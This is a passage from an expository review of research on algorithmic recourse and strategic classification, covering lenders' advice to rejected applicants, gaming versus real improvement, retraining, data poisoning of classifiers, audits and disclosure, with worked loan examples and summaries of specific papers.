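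The running example does not satisfy the second assumption, because repayment in it is certain at an income of 2 and impossible below that. An honest raise to 2 therefore creates no errors, though real repayment rarely depends so sharply on income.

For imperfect classifiers, the result depends on how accurate the rejections were. In the defiant case, the error rate rises if more than half of the rejected people who follow the advice are unqualified. In the compliant case, the guarantee requires a somewhat larger majority, to allow for a boundary slightly in the wrong place. Most useful classifiers should meet both conditions.

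Fokkema and colleagues then ran simulations in which everyone followed the advice. On two artificial datasets, the error rates of all ten classifiers rose, from 3–13 per cent to 22–33 per cent on one and from 12–16 per cent to 29–40 per cent on the other. On a third, made up of two concentric circles, most error rates changed little. The error rate of logistic regression fell from 52 to 36 per cent, because it can produce only a straight boundary and had been doing no better than guessing.

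On census data, the average error rose for 28 of 30 combinations of classifier and recourse method. With Wachter's search, the error rose from 21 to 30 per cent for logistic regression but fell from 15 to 5 per cent for boosted trees. On a credit dataset where only 7 per cent of people had the bad outcome, the error may have fallen, but the estimates were too noisy to be sure. Nobody in the real datasets had acted on advice, so the team used another model to estimate how people's outcomes would change if they did.

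The team concludes that recourse is unsuitable for broad adoption unless it is beneficial nearly all the time. That seems too strict for the compliant case, because accuracy is a poor measure of what the bank and its customers gain. Suppose the bank earns as much on a good loan as it loses on a bad one, which is when a threshold of one half makes sense. Lending to 100 compliant people on the boundary then breaks even, just as rejecting them did, but the number who can repay has risen from 10 to 50. The other 50 default, which is a real harm, though not a net loss to the bank. In the defiant case, the bank makes 10 good loans and 90 bad ones, for a net loss equal to that on 80 bad loans.

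The bank could also advise applicants to move further inside the accepted region. If the applicant moved to a point where she had a 95 per cent chance of repaying, accepting her would be wrong 5 per cent of the time, half as often as rejecting her had been. Fokkema and colleagues reply that existing methods which aim deeper do so to make the advice realistic or robust and don't account for the chance of repayment, so any gain in accuracy is accidental. However, ICR with a high target does account for the chance of repayment.

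### How a bank might protect its accuracy

A bank that expects people to follow its advice can choose a different classifier from the start. Suppose everyone within a certain distance of the boundary will cross it. The bank can then move the boundary back by that distance, so that it accepts exactly the people it would have accepted without recourse.

If people are defiant, retraining only restores the original error rate. The bank has paid for a recourse system, and applicants have worked to reach features that tell the bank nothing new. The threshold of 6 in the strategic classification game had the same effect. If people comply, the error rate typically falls below its original level, because the same customers get loans but some have first become safer borrowers. This is the only case in which Fokkema and colleagues find a gain from recourse. Both results assume that the bank can predict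 who will follow the advice and can train a classifier with the shifted boundary.

Fokkema (2023) points out in a summary for a general audience, *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification*, that this strategy makes loans harder to get. Suppose people in the running example can honestly raise their income by up to 0.5, which adds 1 to their total. The bank raises its threshold from 4 to 5, and a borrower with income 2 and savings 2 now has to increase her income by 0.5 to get a loan she already deserved.

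### When retraining cancels the advice

The applicant has a different worry: whether the advice will still work when she comes back. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study retraining on a mixture of data:

new data = α × original data + (1 − α) × rejected people after following advice

They call recourse performatively valid if the best model for the new data accepts every set of features that the original model accepted, whatever the value of α. The decision threshold stays fixed.

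In the running example, a rule based on income alone fits the original data just as well as the rule based on the total. Suppose the bank advises people to add to their savings, and they do so with borrowed money. The new records contain people with an income of 1 and savings of 3 who defaulted. A rule that requires an income of 2 fits both the old and new records perfectly. If the bank adopts it, the next applicant who borrows 2 will be turned away, while one who gets a raise of 1 will still get her loan.

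König and colleagues use software hiring as their main example. A company's model gives applicants higher scores for a master's degree, which teaches people to program, and for GitHub activity, which good programmers tend to have. Tools can generate a GitHub commit every day. If many rejected applicants use them, GitHub activity stops indicating skill and the next model may stop using it. The degree still indicates skill, so future models will probably keep giving higher scores for it.

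The general test is whether it would help to know who acted on advice. Suppose two applicants have the same features, but one had them all along and the other acquired them by following a recommendation. If both are equally likely to succeed, retraining has no reason to change the model's decision, and the advice stays valid. Theorem 5.2 shows that, if no hidden factor influences several variables at once, this can fail in only two ways:

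1. The advice changes an effect variable, such as GitHub activity.
2. The advice depends on an effect variable, because the classifier or the recourse method uses one to decide who gets advice or what it should be.

Borrowed savings in the running example fail for a different reason, since savings are not an effect of repayment. Nobody in the original data had an income of 1 and savings of 3, so the original rule was not based on any evidence about such people.

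### An examination that patients can fake

A worked example shows how changing an effect variable moves the boundary. A patient in a closed psychiatric facility asks to spend a day outside. Staff have a general score from the patient's history, x_C, and a quick examination of the day's mood, x_E. Let higher numbers mean safer. The patient's true state and the examination result are

Y = X_C + noise, X_E = Y + noise

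where X_C and both noise terms follow a standard normal distribution, and the outing is safe if Y is at least 0. The history and the examination are equally informative, so the best estimate of Y is their average. The chance that the outing is safe works out as Φ((x_C + x_E)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model with a threshold of one half accepts when x_C + x_E is at least 0, which puts its boundary at x_C = −x_E.

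A patient with a general score of −1 and an examination score of 0 has a 24 per cent chance of being safe, and the model rejects her. The easiest advice to follow is to give different answers and score 1 on the examination. The model then estimates her chance at 50 per cent and accepts her. But her answers now give no information about her mood, so only her history is informative. If her mood on the new day is independent of her mood on the old one, her true chance is Φ(−1), or 16 per cent.

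The retrained model rejects patients with scores of −1 and 1, because they are often unsafe. It also rejects everyone else with a negative general score who followed the advice. Patients with a positive general score still pass, because their history alone gives them a better than even chance of being safe. As the share of faked examinations in the data grows, the boundary moves from x_C = −x_E towards x_C = 0, where the examination no longer counts. A very flexible model would need to change its decisions only on the old boundary, where the advice had put everyone, but a simple one has to tilt the whole line, so patients who answer honestly lose the benefit of a good examination.

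### How often retraining cancelled the advice

König and colleagues tested the three methods in five artificial settings and one based on real data, in which a college predicts first-year grades. Each setting had one cause variable and one effect variable. After rejected applicants followed the advice, the team retrained the model on a mix of data, two thirds from before the advice and one third from after it. The table shows, in percentage points, how far acceptance fell among people who had followed the advice. It gives both figures where the two versions of causal recourse differ.

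| Setting | Counterfactual explanations | Causal recourse | ICR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | 94 | 90, 93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | 88 | 87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | 1 | 1, 16 | 0 |
| Cubed equations | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| College grades | 81 | 79, 81 | 0 |

In the college setting, acceptance fell by around 80 points for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, while ICR was unaffected in every setting. These effects are large, but the team set the costs so that gaming the classifier by changing the effect variable was always the more attractive option. The experiment cannot show how often that is true in practice. The team also simulated the college applicants, using a linear model fitted to real records with a causal graph from earlier research. In the nonlinear setting with multiplicative noise,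 advice to change the effect variable mostly still led to acceptance, so a shift in the data does not always reverse decisions.

### Advice limited to causes can fail too

Recommending only changes to causes removes one of the two sources of failure in Theorem 5.2. The other remains if the classifier uses an effect variable to decide whom to reject. In an example from König and colleagues, half of all applicants have a degree, and every applicant has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. An applicant with a degree is qualified if her autonomy is above 0.45, and one without a degree needs more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified applicants are.

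The model accepts people with a degree, because 55 per cent of them are qualified, and people without a degree who are active on GitHub, because all of them are qualified. It rejects only people with neither, whose autonomy is at most 0.55. Suppose everyone it rejects follows advice to get a degree. The degree makes those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 qualified, but they are only 18 per cent of the group (0.10/0.55).

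On paper, they now look the same as everyone else with a degree and GitHub activity. If they make up a fifth of that group in the new data, the share who are qualified falls to

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 18% = 47.6%

The paper gives 48.4 per cent, but both figures are below one half, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never received advice. A share of about 14 per cent would be enough to cause this.

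The individual version of ICR would avoid this failure if its target were reasonably high. It would calculate from the applicant's empty GitHub profile that a degree gives her only an 18 per cent chance of becoming qualified, and would not recommend one. The version that uses only the causal graph could still recommend a degree, because a degree makes 55 per cent of the whole population qualified.

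The company could also remove GitHub activity from its model. Theorem 5.2 implies that this would work, but in this example it would lower accuracy from 77.5 to 55 per cent. König and colleagues add that whoever provides the explanations may have no control over the model.

They identify two situations in which advice limited to causes is safe even if the classifier uses effects. In the first, the hidden factors are redrawn before the person reapplies, as with a patient's daily mood. In the second, the features reveal the same information about the hidden factors before and after the action. Many common equations have this property, including linear ones with additive noise. The degree example lacks it because GitHub activity reveals autonomy only in people without a degree.

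Even then, the guarantee holds only if the threshold doesn't change. König and colleagues noted in 2021 that the threshold may rise if it controls access to something scarce. If a college has 100 places and 200 rejected applicants really improve, at least 100 of them will be rejected again.

### Computing the classifier and the advice together

Avasarala and colleagues bring retraining into the design of the classifier. Their lender predicts a numerical score, w·x, and recommends the action that raises the score most after subtracting the cost of effort. If costs grow with the square of the change, the recommended action is

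a = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

where C contains the costs, G spreads each change to the features it influences, and κ sets how strongly people respond. The action may also change the true outcome, through a separate list of causal effects. The weights therefore determine the actions, the actions change the data, and the data determine the next set of weights. The team looks for stable weights, which retraining on the resulting data would leave unchanged.

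A case with one feature shows how this loop behaves. Suppose the feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the true outcome equals the feature, so the correct weight is 1. People respond to a weight of w by faking an increase of kw. Refitting the model to the new data gives a weight of

1 / (1 + k²w²)

With k = 1, the weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then to 0.8 and 0.61, and settles at about 0.68. With k = 3, it ends up alternating between 0.13 and 0.87. If an applicant acts on the advice while the weight is high, the weight will have fallen by the time she returns.

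Avasarala and colleagues use two procedures from research on performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they predict. Repeated risk minimisation refits the model completely in each round, as in the example above, while repeated gradient descent takes a small step towards a better fit. They prove that both converge if κ is small enough. For complete refitting, κ must be below γ/(βΛ), where γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the loss, and Λ grows with the strength of the causal links and shrinks as actions become harder.

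They tested the procedures on a partly synthetic loan dataset with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The theorem guaranteed convergence only for response strengths up to about 10⁻⁸, because it relies on a worst-case estimate of smoothness. In practice, complete refitting converged at every strength tested on the Taiwanese data. On the loan data it converged at lower strengths but failed at 5, 10 and 15. The gradient descent updates shrank steadily on both datasets, though they did not always reach the team's stopping threshold. The guarantee therefore hardly helps predict whether a real lender's retraining will converge.

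The stable models predicted outcomes better than a model that ignored people's responses, and their advantage grew with κ. They also came close to the best model found in an extensive random search.

These results are weaker evidence about recourse than they seem. The formula for the recommended action does not contain x, so everyone receives the same advice, including people with excellent scores, and following it shifts all the data by the same amount. The score has no intercept, a constant added to every prediction. If it had one, retraining could compensate for the whole shift by adjusting that constant, and the weights would not change. In the example with one feature, the weight would stay at 1 for any k. Much of the instability, and of the advantage over the ordinary model, may come from leaving the intercept out.

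The lender's objective also rewards only accurate prediction, not improvement. The experiments measure prediction error, convergence and which features change, but do not compare how much gaming occurs under different models. For the Taiwanese data, the outcomes come from a fitted model, not observed repayment. The paper describes these outcomes as predicted probabilities from "default labels", yet its lender treats higher scores as better. Either the description omits a reversal, or the advice directs people toward a higher predicted probability of default.

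### Poisoned training data

Retraining also lets outsiders interfere with recourse through data poisoning, which means adding records to the training data so that the resulting model behaves as they want. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used poisoning to increase how much people must change to get a favorable decision.

The algorithm picks rejected people who are close to the boundary and computes several counterfactuals for each. It then creates new records at those points or slightly beyond them, and labels them as rejections. In the running example, the attacker might add people with an income and savings of 2.1 each who supposedly failed to repay. If retraining raises the classifier's threshold, every rejected applicant needs a bigger raise. The attacker has to be able to query the model and generate counterfactuals,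 but does not need to know how it works inside.

The team tested the attack on credit, diabetes and crime data, using three types of classifier and four recourse methods. When the attack targeted everyone, the median cost of recourse rose in 33 of 36 combinations. Poisoned records made up 10 per cent of the data for two recourse methods. The other two, which look for realistic counterfactuals, were harder to attack, and the shares were 20 and 40 per cent. Targeting one sex or racial group widened the gap in cost between groups in 35 of 36 combinations, though often only slightly and with up to half the data poisoned.

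Artelt and colleagues call even the smaller amounts of poisoned data a serious threat. For a bank that trains on its own loan records, 10 per cent is a lot to poison, since an attacker would need inside access or thousands of fake customers. A lender that buys data from others is more exposed. Accuracy also fell as the share of poisoned records grew, which might alert the bank. Two standard methods for detecting unusual records missed more of the poisoned ones than random guessing would have.

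Applicants who game the classifier can have much the same effect without meaning to. They too leave records just inside the accepted region with bad outcomes, and retraining on those records moves the boundary further from later applicants. But their records are true, so the bank would be wrong to delete them.

### What if the causal model is wrong?

The main objection to ICR and related methods is that they need causal knowledge that banks seldom have. König and colleagues concede that causal models and graphs are rarely available in practice, and that it is difficult to test for hidden factors. Avasarala and colleagues also take the causal graph as given. If the causal model is wrong, ICR can produce the kind of advice it is meant to prevent. If the bank in the running example wrongly believed that savings cause repayment, ICR would recommend adding to savings and give a high probability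 of improvement. An applicant might reasonably trust this more than an ordinary counterfactual explanation, which includes no claim about repayment.

König and colleagues answer, correctly if incompletely, that nobody can guide action without causal knowledge. A bank that sends counterfactual explanations as advice also relies on the causal assumption that changing the listed features will help the applicant, and it has usually not examined that assumption. Miller and colleagues' result about incentives also suggests that a bank cannot avoid the causal question by choosing a different method.

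The methods also differ in how much causal knowledge they require. Precise guarantees, such as a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, require a structural causal model's full equations or at least a correct causal graph. Leaving out bad advice requires much less. An employer can know without such a model that automatic commits do not teach people to program, and a lender can be fairly sure that a month's loan from a relative does not make anyone more creditworthy. In 2021, König and colleagues proposed a version of this approach that restricts advice to causes of the outcome without calculating the size of their effects. It still needs the causal graph to show that the model's predictions will remain accurate after people follow the advice, and, like the feature labels that Chen and colleagues use, it cannot distinguish honest saving from borrowing.

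Retraining can supply some of the missing knowledge. People who follow the advice get loans, so the bank finds out whether they repay and can compare them with borrowers who had the same features without any advice. If those who added to their savings on the bank's advice default more often, the bank learns that the advice was bad. König and colleagues cite research that uses people's strategic responses to identify which features are causes. The comparison is more reliable if the bank varies its advice at random. But the first applicants may be harmed by bad advice before the bank discovers the problem, and a bank that has promised to honour its advice will have to lend to them anyway.

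## What decision-makers can disclose, withhold and verify

A bank can choose how much to tell rejected applicants and how closely to check the figures they report when they reapply. Both choices affect whether applicants become more creditworthy or game the classifier. Most research on recourse assumes that the bank advises everyone it rejects and accepts their new figures without checking.

### A limited set of explanations

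If a bank tailored an explanation to every applicant, someone posing as many different people could eventually piece together its decision rule. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020), therefore limit the bank to k explanations in total. Each explanation describes a set of features that the bank accepts. A rejected applicant sees one of them and changes her features to match if that costs no more than acceptance is worth to her. The bank's utility is

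average of π(x) · (P(repay | x) − γ)

where π(x) is the chance that it accepts someone with features x, γ is the repayment rate at which lending breaks even, and the average covers everyone's features after they have responded.

Finding the best k explanations is NP-hard, but a greedy method achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible utility. It starts with no explanations and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the bank's utility most. If a new explanation would suit 60 applicants, but 40 of them can already follow another that serves the bank just as well, the bank gains only from the other 20. Because returns diminish in this way, at least one explanation from the best possible set must close 1/k or more of the utility gap between that set and the current one, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After k additions, less than 37 per cent of the original gap remains.

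The bank shows an applicant the explanation that most increases the bank's utility, chosen from those she would be willing to follow. This explanation may demand more of her than the easiest one would. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this choice by arguing that a larger improvement probably serves her better in the long run.

If the bank can also choose its decision rule together with the explanations, its best rule rejects some people who are already good risks. Suppose lending breaks even at a repayment rate of 70 per cent, and an applicant with an 80 per cent chance of repaying would be willing to make the changes described in an explanation, which would raise her chance to 90 per cent. The bank turns her down so that she will make those changes.

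The experiments used LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2018, with people's features grouped into 400 combinations, and a bank's credit card records, with 3,200 combinations. The bank could use 20 explanations for the loans and 160 for the cards. Optimising the explanations, with or without changing the decision rule, earned more than giving no explanations, the ones easiest to act on, or a varied set. On the card data, most people did not improve when the bank optimised only its explanations, but many did when it also changed its decision rule. On the loan data, a few explanations were enough to produce the gains, and most of those gains remained when applicants were likely to see a second explanation meant for someone else.

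When the greedy method chose 32 explanations for the card data, it left out the people over 60 who could have improved. Reserving some explanations for each age group spread the improvement more evenly.

Like Shrivastava and colleagues, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that people who change their features become as likely to repay as people who already had those features, so padded savings would count as improvement. The experiments therefore support limited disclosure as a way to steer honest effort, but they do not test whether it prevents gaming.

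### Advice that exaggerates the gain

Partial information can also hurt the people who act on it. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback*, consider drivers who want a lower insurance premium. The insurer shows each driver a simpler formula that approximates its true one near her present features. If a £200 course would cut her premium by £300 under the simpler formula, she takes it. If the true cut is £100, she loses £100.

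For a driver with features x, Vo and colleagues prove that an insurer can rule out such losses, whatever her costs, only if

f(x) − f(x′) ≤ g(x) − g(x′)

for every x′ with a lower true premium. In words, the explanation must never promise a larger saving than the driver would get. If the inequality also holds for changes that do not lower the premium, it is enough to protect her.

Common approximations can fail this test badly. In one simulation, the true formula was g(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1, and each person saw the quadratic curve that best matched it at their own position. Someone at x = 0.5 has a true score of 0.81. Their curve predicts that moving to x = 1 would lower it to 0.69, but the move would actually raise it to 1. Of 100 simulated people, 49 ended up worse off after responding.

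An action recommendation avoids the problem by naming one change and stating the exact prediction that would follow. The driver knows how much money or effort the change would take, so she can weigh that against the new prediction and ignore the recommendation if it is not worthwhile. In the same simulation, recommendations left nobody worse off, even though they were chosen at random. Vo and colleagues also prove that if people with the same features respond alike to the same explanation, recommendations can produce any harmless response that another kind of explanation could. Under that condition, an insurer that wants to avoid misleading people gives up nothing by using recommendations.

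"Harmless" here means only that the changed prediction is worth what the person gives up to get it. An applicant who pads her savings, gets the loan and then defaults would count as unharmed. The guarantee also holds only if she gets the promised prediction, and she may not if her figures were slightly wrong or the bank retrains its model before she returns.

Harris, Chen and colleagues, in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2022), use the theory of Bayesian persuasion to design recommendations that make applicants as likely as possible to take the actions the decision-maker wants. In Bayesian persuasion, an informed party commits in advance to a policy for what it will reveal. The other party knows the policy, updates her beliefs and does what is best for her.

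In the running example, suppose a loan is worth 2 to the applicant, a raise of 1 costs her 1, and padding her savings by 2 costs 0.2. She thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the bank requires a total of 4, and a 25 per cent chance that it looks only at income and requires 2. The raise gets her the loan under either rule, for a gain of 2 − 1 = 1. Padding works only if savings count, so its expected gain is 0.75 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.3. With no further information, she pads.

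Now suppose the bank commits to a disclosure policy before it chooses its rule. If only income counts, it will always recommend a raise. If savings count, it will recommend a raise half the time and otherwise disclose that savings count. An applicant who hears "get a raise" puts the chance that savings count at 60 per cent. Padding her savings then has an expected gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 = 1, the same as getting a raise, so she has no reason to ignore the advice.

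| What the bank reveals | Chance that the applicant gets a raise |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Its exact rule | 25% |
| A recommendation under the policy above | 62.5% |

The policy works better than both secrecy and full disclosure, but the bank has to know what the applicant believes and how much money or effort each action would take her. It also stops working if rejected applicants talk to each other, because those who learned that savings count will tell the others.

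### When a bank would rather say nothing

A profit-seeking bank may withhold recourse altogether if applicants share its advice. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models applicants who do not know the classifier, but some of whom post their accepted features or their recourse advice on a forum. Others can then copy those features into their own applications without changing their real circumstances. The bank gains 1 from each loan that is repaid and loses 1 on each default. Suppose advice would turn one applicant into a good borrower, but there is a 50 per cent chance that she shares it and three others copy it, get loans and default. The bank expects to gain 1 from her loan and lose 1.5 on the others, so it withholds the advice.

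Chen and colleagues find that a bank trying to prevent manipulation often withholds recourse from most or all rejected applicants. Getting accepted then takes more effort on average, and disadvantaged groups often bear most of the increase. Withholding recourse can also encourage manipulation, because it is the only option left to people who have no honest way to get a loan.

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose that a government or other third party pay part of the cost of recourse. In their experiments, subsidies reduced the unfairness and led banks to offer more recourse. Subsidies need no inspectors and cannot punish an honest applicant by mistake, but they work poorly where faking costs almost nothing. In the running example, a subsidy would have to cover more than 80 per cent of the cost of a raise to make honest effort cheaper than padding.

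The case against withholding also applies to incomplete advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes an applicant whose lender considers income and length of employment but mentions only income. He moves to a better-paid job, which resets his length of employment, and the lender rejects him again. If he had known about both features, he might have stayed in his job and waited for a raise.

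Choosing what to reveal also gives the lender power over the applicant. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans, so a lender could explain how to qualify for an expensive loan and not mention how to qualify for a cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that the law might require them to give advice in the applicant's interest, as it requires lawyers to do for their clients.

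Another drawback of secrecy is that it favours anyone who can learn the rule by other means, such as a friend of an employee or a client of a well-informed adviser. In Colombia, manipulation of a welfare score rose after local officials found out how it worked. Although anyone can game a published rule, keeping it secret still lets the well connected game it and leaves honest applicants without connections to guess.

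### What repeated requests reveal

Lenders could address some of these objections by offering several routes to acceptance, or a simulator for trying out changes. Barocas and colleagues point out that enough answers of this kind may reveal the model. In the running example, two different explanations would be enough, because each gives a point on the line where income and savings total 4, and two points determine a line.

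Counterfactual explanations can expose complex models too. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations*, showed that someone who collects counterfactuals can use them to train a close copy of the model. A competitor could use the copy to avoid the cost of developing its own model, and a dishonest applicant could test versions of an application on it without the bank noticing.

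The people whose records trained the model may also lose privacy. Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, found that the distance between a person's features and the recommended ones can help an outsider infer whether that person was in the training data. If a lender trained its model only on people in debt counselling, for example, knowing that someone was in the data would reveal that they had been in counselling.

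A bank can verify who is asking and limit repeat requests. It can also draw its advice from a small fixed set, as Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez propose. Training with differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the model, but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Limiting requests makes it harder for honest applicants to explore their options, so a bank might reasonably allow more requests from people whose identity and figures it has already checked.

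### How much checking makes padding a bad bet

Verification lets a bank disclose its rule without inviting everyone to exploit it. Let V be the value of the loan to the applicant, F the penalty for faking, and p the chance that the bank catches a faked application. An applicant whom the bank catches loses the loan and pays the penalty. In the running example, the two options give her

- Raise income by 1: V − 1
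- Pad savings by 2: (1 − p)V − pF − 0.2

Padding is worse than the raise when

p(V + F) > 0.8

The right-hand side is the 0.8 she saves by padding. If the loan is worth 2 to her, the bank needs the following detection rates.

| Penalty, on top of losing the loan | Detection rate above which padding is worse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 14 | 5% |

To achieve the same overall detection rate, a check that spots borrowed savings only half the time has to cover twice as many applications as one that always spots them. A bank that looks only at the current balance would not detect that the money was borrowed, because it really is in the account. Asking for several months of statements would be more effective.

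The calculation is a case of a general condition in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026). The calculation assumes that the loan is worth at least 1 to the applicant. If it is worth only 0.5, a raise is not worthwhile, so enough checking will stop her from padding, but she will give up instead of improving.

People close to the threshold need less deterrence. Each point of total costs 0.5 to earn through a raise and 0.1 to fake. Someone with income and savings of 1.9 each is 0.2 points short, so padding spares her only 0.08. With no extra penalty, a detection rate above 4 per cent deters her. Nobody in the example can borrow more than 2, so a rate above 40 per cent deters everyone.

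Checking can therefore make a useful but easily faked feature safe to use again. The bank could keep savings in its score without raising the threshold for sound borrowers or incurring the loss of accuracy that Kireev and colleagues saw when they removed every changeable feature.

### Which applications to check, and how hard to punish

Estornell, Chen and colleagues, in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification* (2023), study a bank that can afford a limited number of audits and announces its policy in advance. In their model, faking costs nothing unless the bank discovers it. If everyone values a loan equally, an applicant prefers recourse to faking when

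audit probability ≥ cost of recourse / (value of loan + fine)

For the running example this gives 50 per cent with no fine, compared with 40 per cent when padding itself costs 0.2.

They prove that the bank should audit every application that qualifies for acceptance with the same probability, even though some look more suspicious than others. An applicant who can report anything will report whichever accepted features the bank checks least, so extra audits elsewhere do not deter her. The result depends on all lies being equally easy. If forging a payslip is harder than overstating savings, the bank should concentrate its audits on savings.

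The same policy is best for a bank that wants profit and for one that wants as many people as possible to choose recourse. Estornell and colleagues also show that even a profit-seeking bank may want to spend a considerable part of its audit budget on subsidising recourse, which lowers the cost of recourse for applicants instead of raising the chance of an audit.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let the bank choose a separate audit rate for each feature. Someone who can fake either income or savings gives up only when the bank audits both often enough. When many applicants have such alternatives and the number of audits is capped, finding the best allocation is NP-hard. If the bank instead pays for each audit with no cap, and aims to deter as many people as possible, the problem can be solved efficiently.

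The best policy usually leaves some gaming. People differ in how much they would lose if the bank caught them, and a uniform audit rate first deters those with the most to lose. Deterring the rest may cost more than it saves, so some remaining fraud does not prove that the audits have failed.

Audits can also lead to accusations against honest people. The applicant responds only to the product p(V + F), so frequent checks with a light penalty deter her just as effectively as rare checks with a harsh one. A bank that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers the harsh penalty because it needs fewer inspections. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks with a light penalty.

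Suppose 2 per cent of audits on honest applicants wrongly accuse them. With a 40 per cent audit rate and no extra penalty, one honest applicant in 125 loses a loan worth 2. With a 10 per cent rate and a penalty of 6, one in 500 loses 8 in total. The average loss is the same, but the second policy could ruin an honest applicant. That is a good reason to prefer the first, especially as a wrongly accused applicant may struggle to prove her innocence.

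### Detection and transparency in simulated populations

In *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification* (2022), Barsotti, Koçer and Santos simulated how transparency and detection interact. Each of 100 people has a true value for a feature, such as income, and a reported value. A bank sees only the reported value and tells people its threshold with some noise. The chance of detection rises with the size of the lie.

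In one of their settings, acceptance adds 1 to a person's utility, each unit of real improvement subtracts 3, each unit of faking subtracts 1.5, and being caught subtracts 4.5. Someone who is 0.2 short of acceptance ends up with 0.4 if she improves. If detection is weak, faking the 0.2 has a 0.8 per cent chance of being caught and an expected utility of about 0.66, so she fakes. If the chance of being caught equals the amount faked, here 20 per cent, the expected utility of faking falls to −0.4, so she improves.

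Across the simulations, the bank accepted more bad applicants when it gave precise feedback and fewer when it gave noisy feedback. When the bank could detect manipulation effectively, precise feedback did no damage. Noise is a poor substitute for detection because it works partly by making people misjudge the threshold, including honest people who are trying to improve.

Imitation also reduced the damage. Some people near the threshold copied others who were too far away to try, and did not lie. Some of those far away copied small lies that were not enough to get them accepted, which did the bank no harm but gained them nothing. These results come from a model with one real feature and assumed costs, so they show how detection could make transparency safe, but not how good a real bank's detection is.

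*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) extends the analysis to many lenders and applicants who adapt to each other over time. Strategies spread when they earn more than average. Moderate lenders accept creditworthy people as they are. Strict lenders reject fakers, but also creditworthy people who make no extra effort. In the main settings, half the applicants are creditworthy, a loan is worth 50 to an applicant, improving costs 5 and faking costs 1. A lender gains 10 on a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one.

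| Scenario | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|
| Moderate lenders cannot detect faking | All lenders are strict, creditworthy people make needless effort, and the others fake |
| Moderate lenders detect all faking | From 96% of starting points, all lenders are moderate, creditworthy people do nothing extra, and the others improve |
| Strict lenders offer recourse and detect faking | Usually both kinds of lender survive and the others improve, but creditworthy people make needless effort |

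From some starting points, the third scenario produces cycles. When nearly all lenders are moderate, applicants gain by faking, so more of them do it. Lenders then lose money and more of them become strict, which makes improvement worthwhile again. But strict lenders lose creditworthy customers, so some return to moderate lending. The cycles circle a point where 8 per cent of lenders are strict and 20 per cent of the uncreditworthy applicants fake. At that point, an 8 per cent chance of losing a loan worth 50 is an expected loss of 4, which equals what faking saves. This is the audit condition again, with strict lenders acting as the auditors.

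Couto and colleagues assumed that strict lenders catch everyone who pretends to have followed the advice. The third scenario is therefore evidence for combining recourse with detection, since they did not test recourse without it.

They also found that faster retraining can make lenders more likely to end up tolerating faking. In a setting where 85 per cent of applicants were creditworthy and lenders could not detect faking at a moderate threshold, lenders ended up tolerating faking from 30 per cent of starting points. This rose to 52 per cent when they adapted five times as fast. They note that earlier work with a single decision-maker found faster updating safer, so the effect may depend on competition between lenders.

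### When places are limited

When a college or employer has a fixed number of places, advice that is valid for one applicant may fail because others follow it too. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments*, model a selector that always accepts the top fraction of candidates. The selector scores candidates by features typical of those it accepts, and tells rejected candidates which way to improve. As they improve, the score needed for a place rises, so they have to improve again.

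For a candidate who is Δ points short, the least effort that would reach the present threshold is

Δ² / (2‖w_A‖²)

where w_A lists the weights on features she can change. Twice the shortfall takes four times the effort, and small weights on changeable features make even a narrow miss expensive.

Yang and Zhu simulated admissions based on university grades, which candidates could not change, and scores on the GRE, an entrance test with a maximum of 340. Rejected candidates raised their test scores quickly over the first 20 rounds and slowly over the next 20, as they neared the maximum. Average scores rose throughout, but the number of places did not increase. Once the test no longer separates candidates, selection depends on grades, and those who started with low grades remain excluded.

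The conclusion that early winners set the standard follows partly from how the model defines the score, which includes no measure of who would succeed. Yang and Zhu also state that the gap between the groups widens whenever the accepted group's average moves further than the rejected group's. That is true only if the accepted group's average moves away from the rejected group's.

Regardless of these details, a college cannot promise a place to everyone who follows its advice unless it reserves places for them. It could honestly give last year's threshold and say that this year's may be higher. Faking also does more direct harm when places are limited, because each successful liar takes a place from someone else.

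*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a simple optimal audit policy for decision-makers that accept everyone above a threshold, but finds that good policies are much harder to identify when only the top k candidates succeed. Even with only two candidates, determining whether any audit policy can make people truthful is computationally intractable in general.

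### What the law requires lenders to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that refuses an application to give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the key factors behind a credit score it used.

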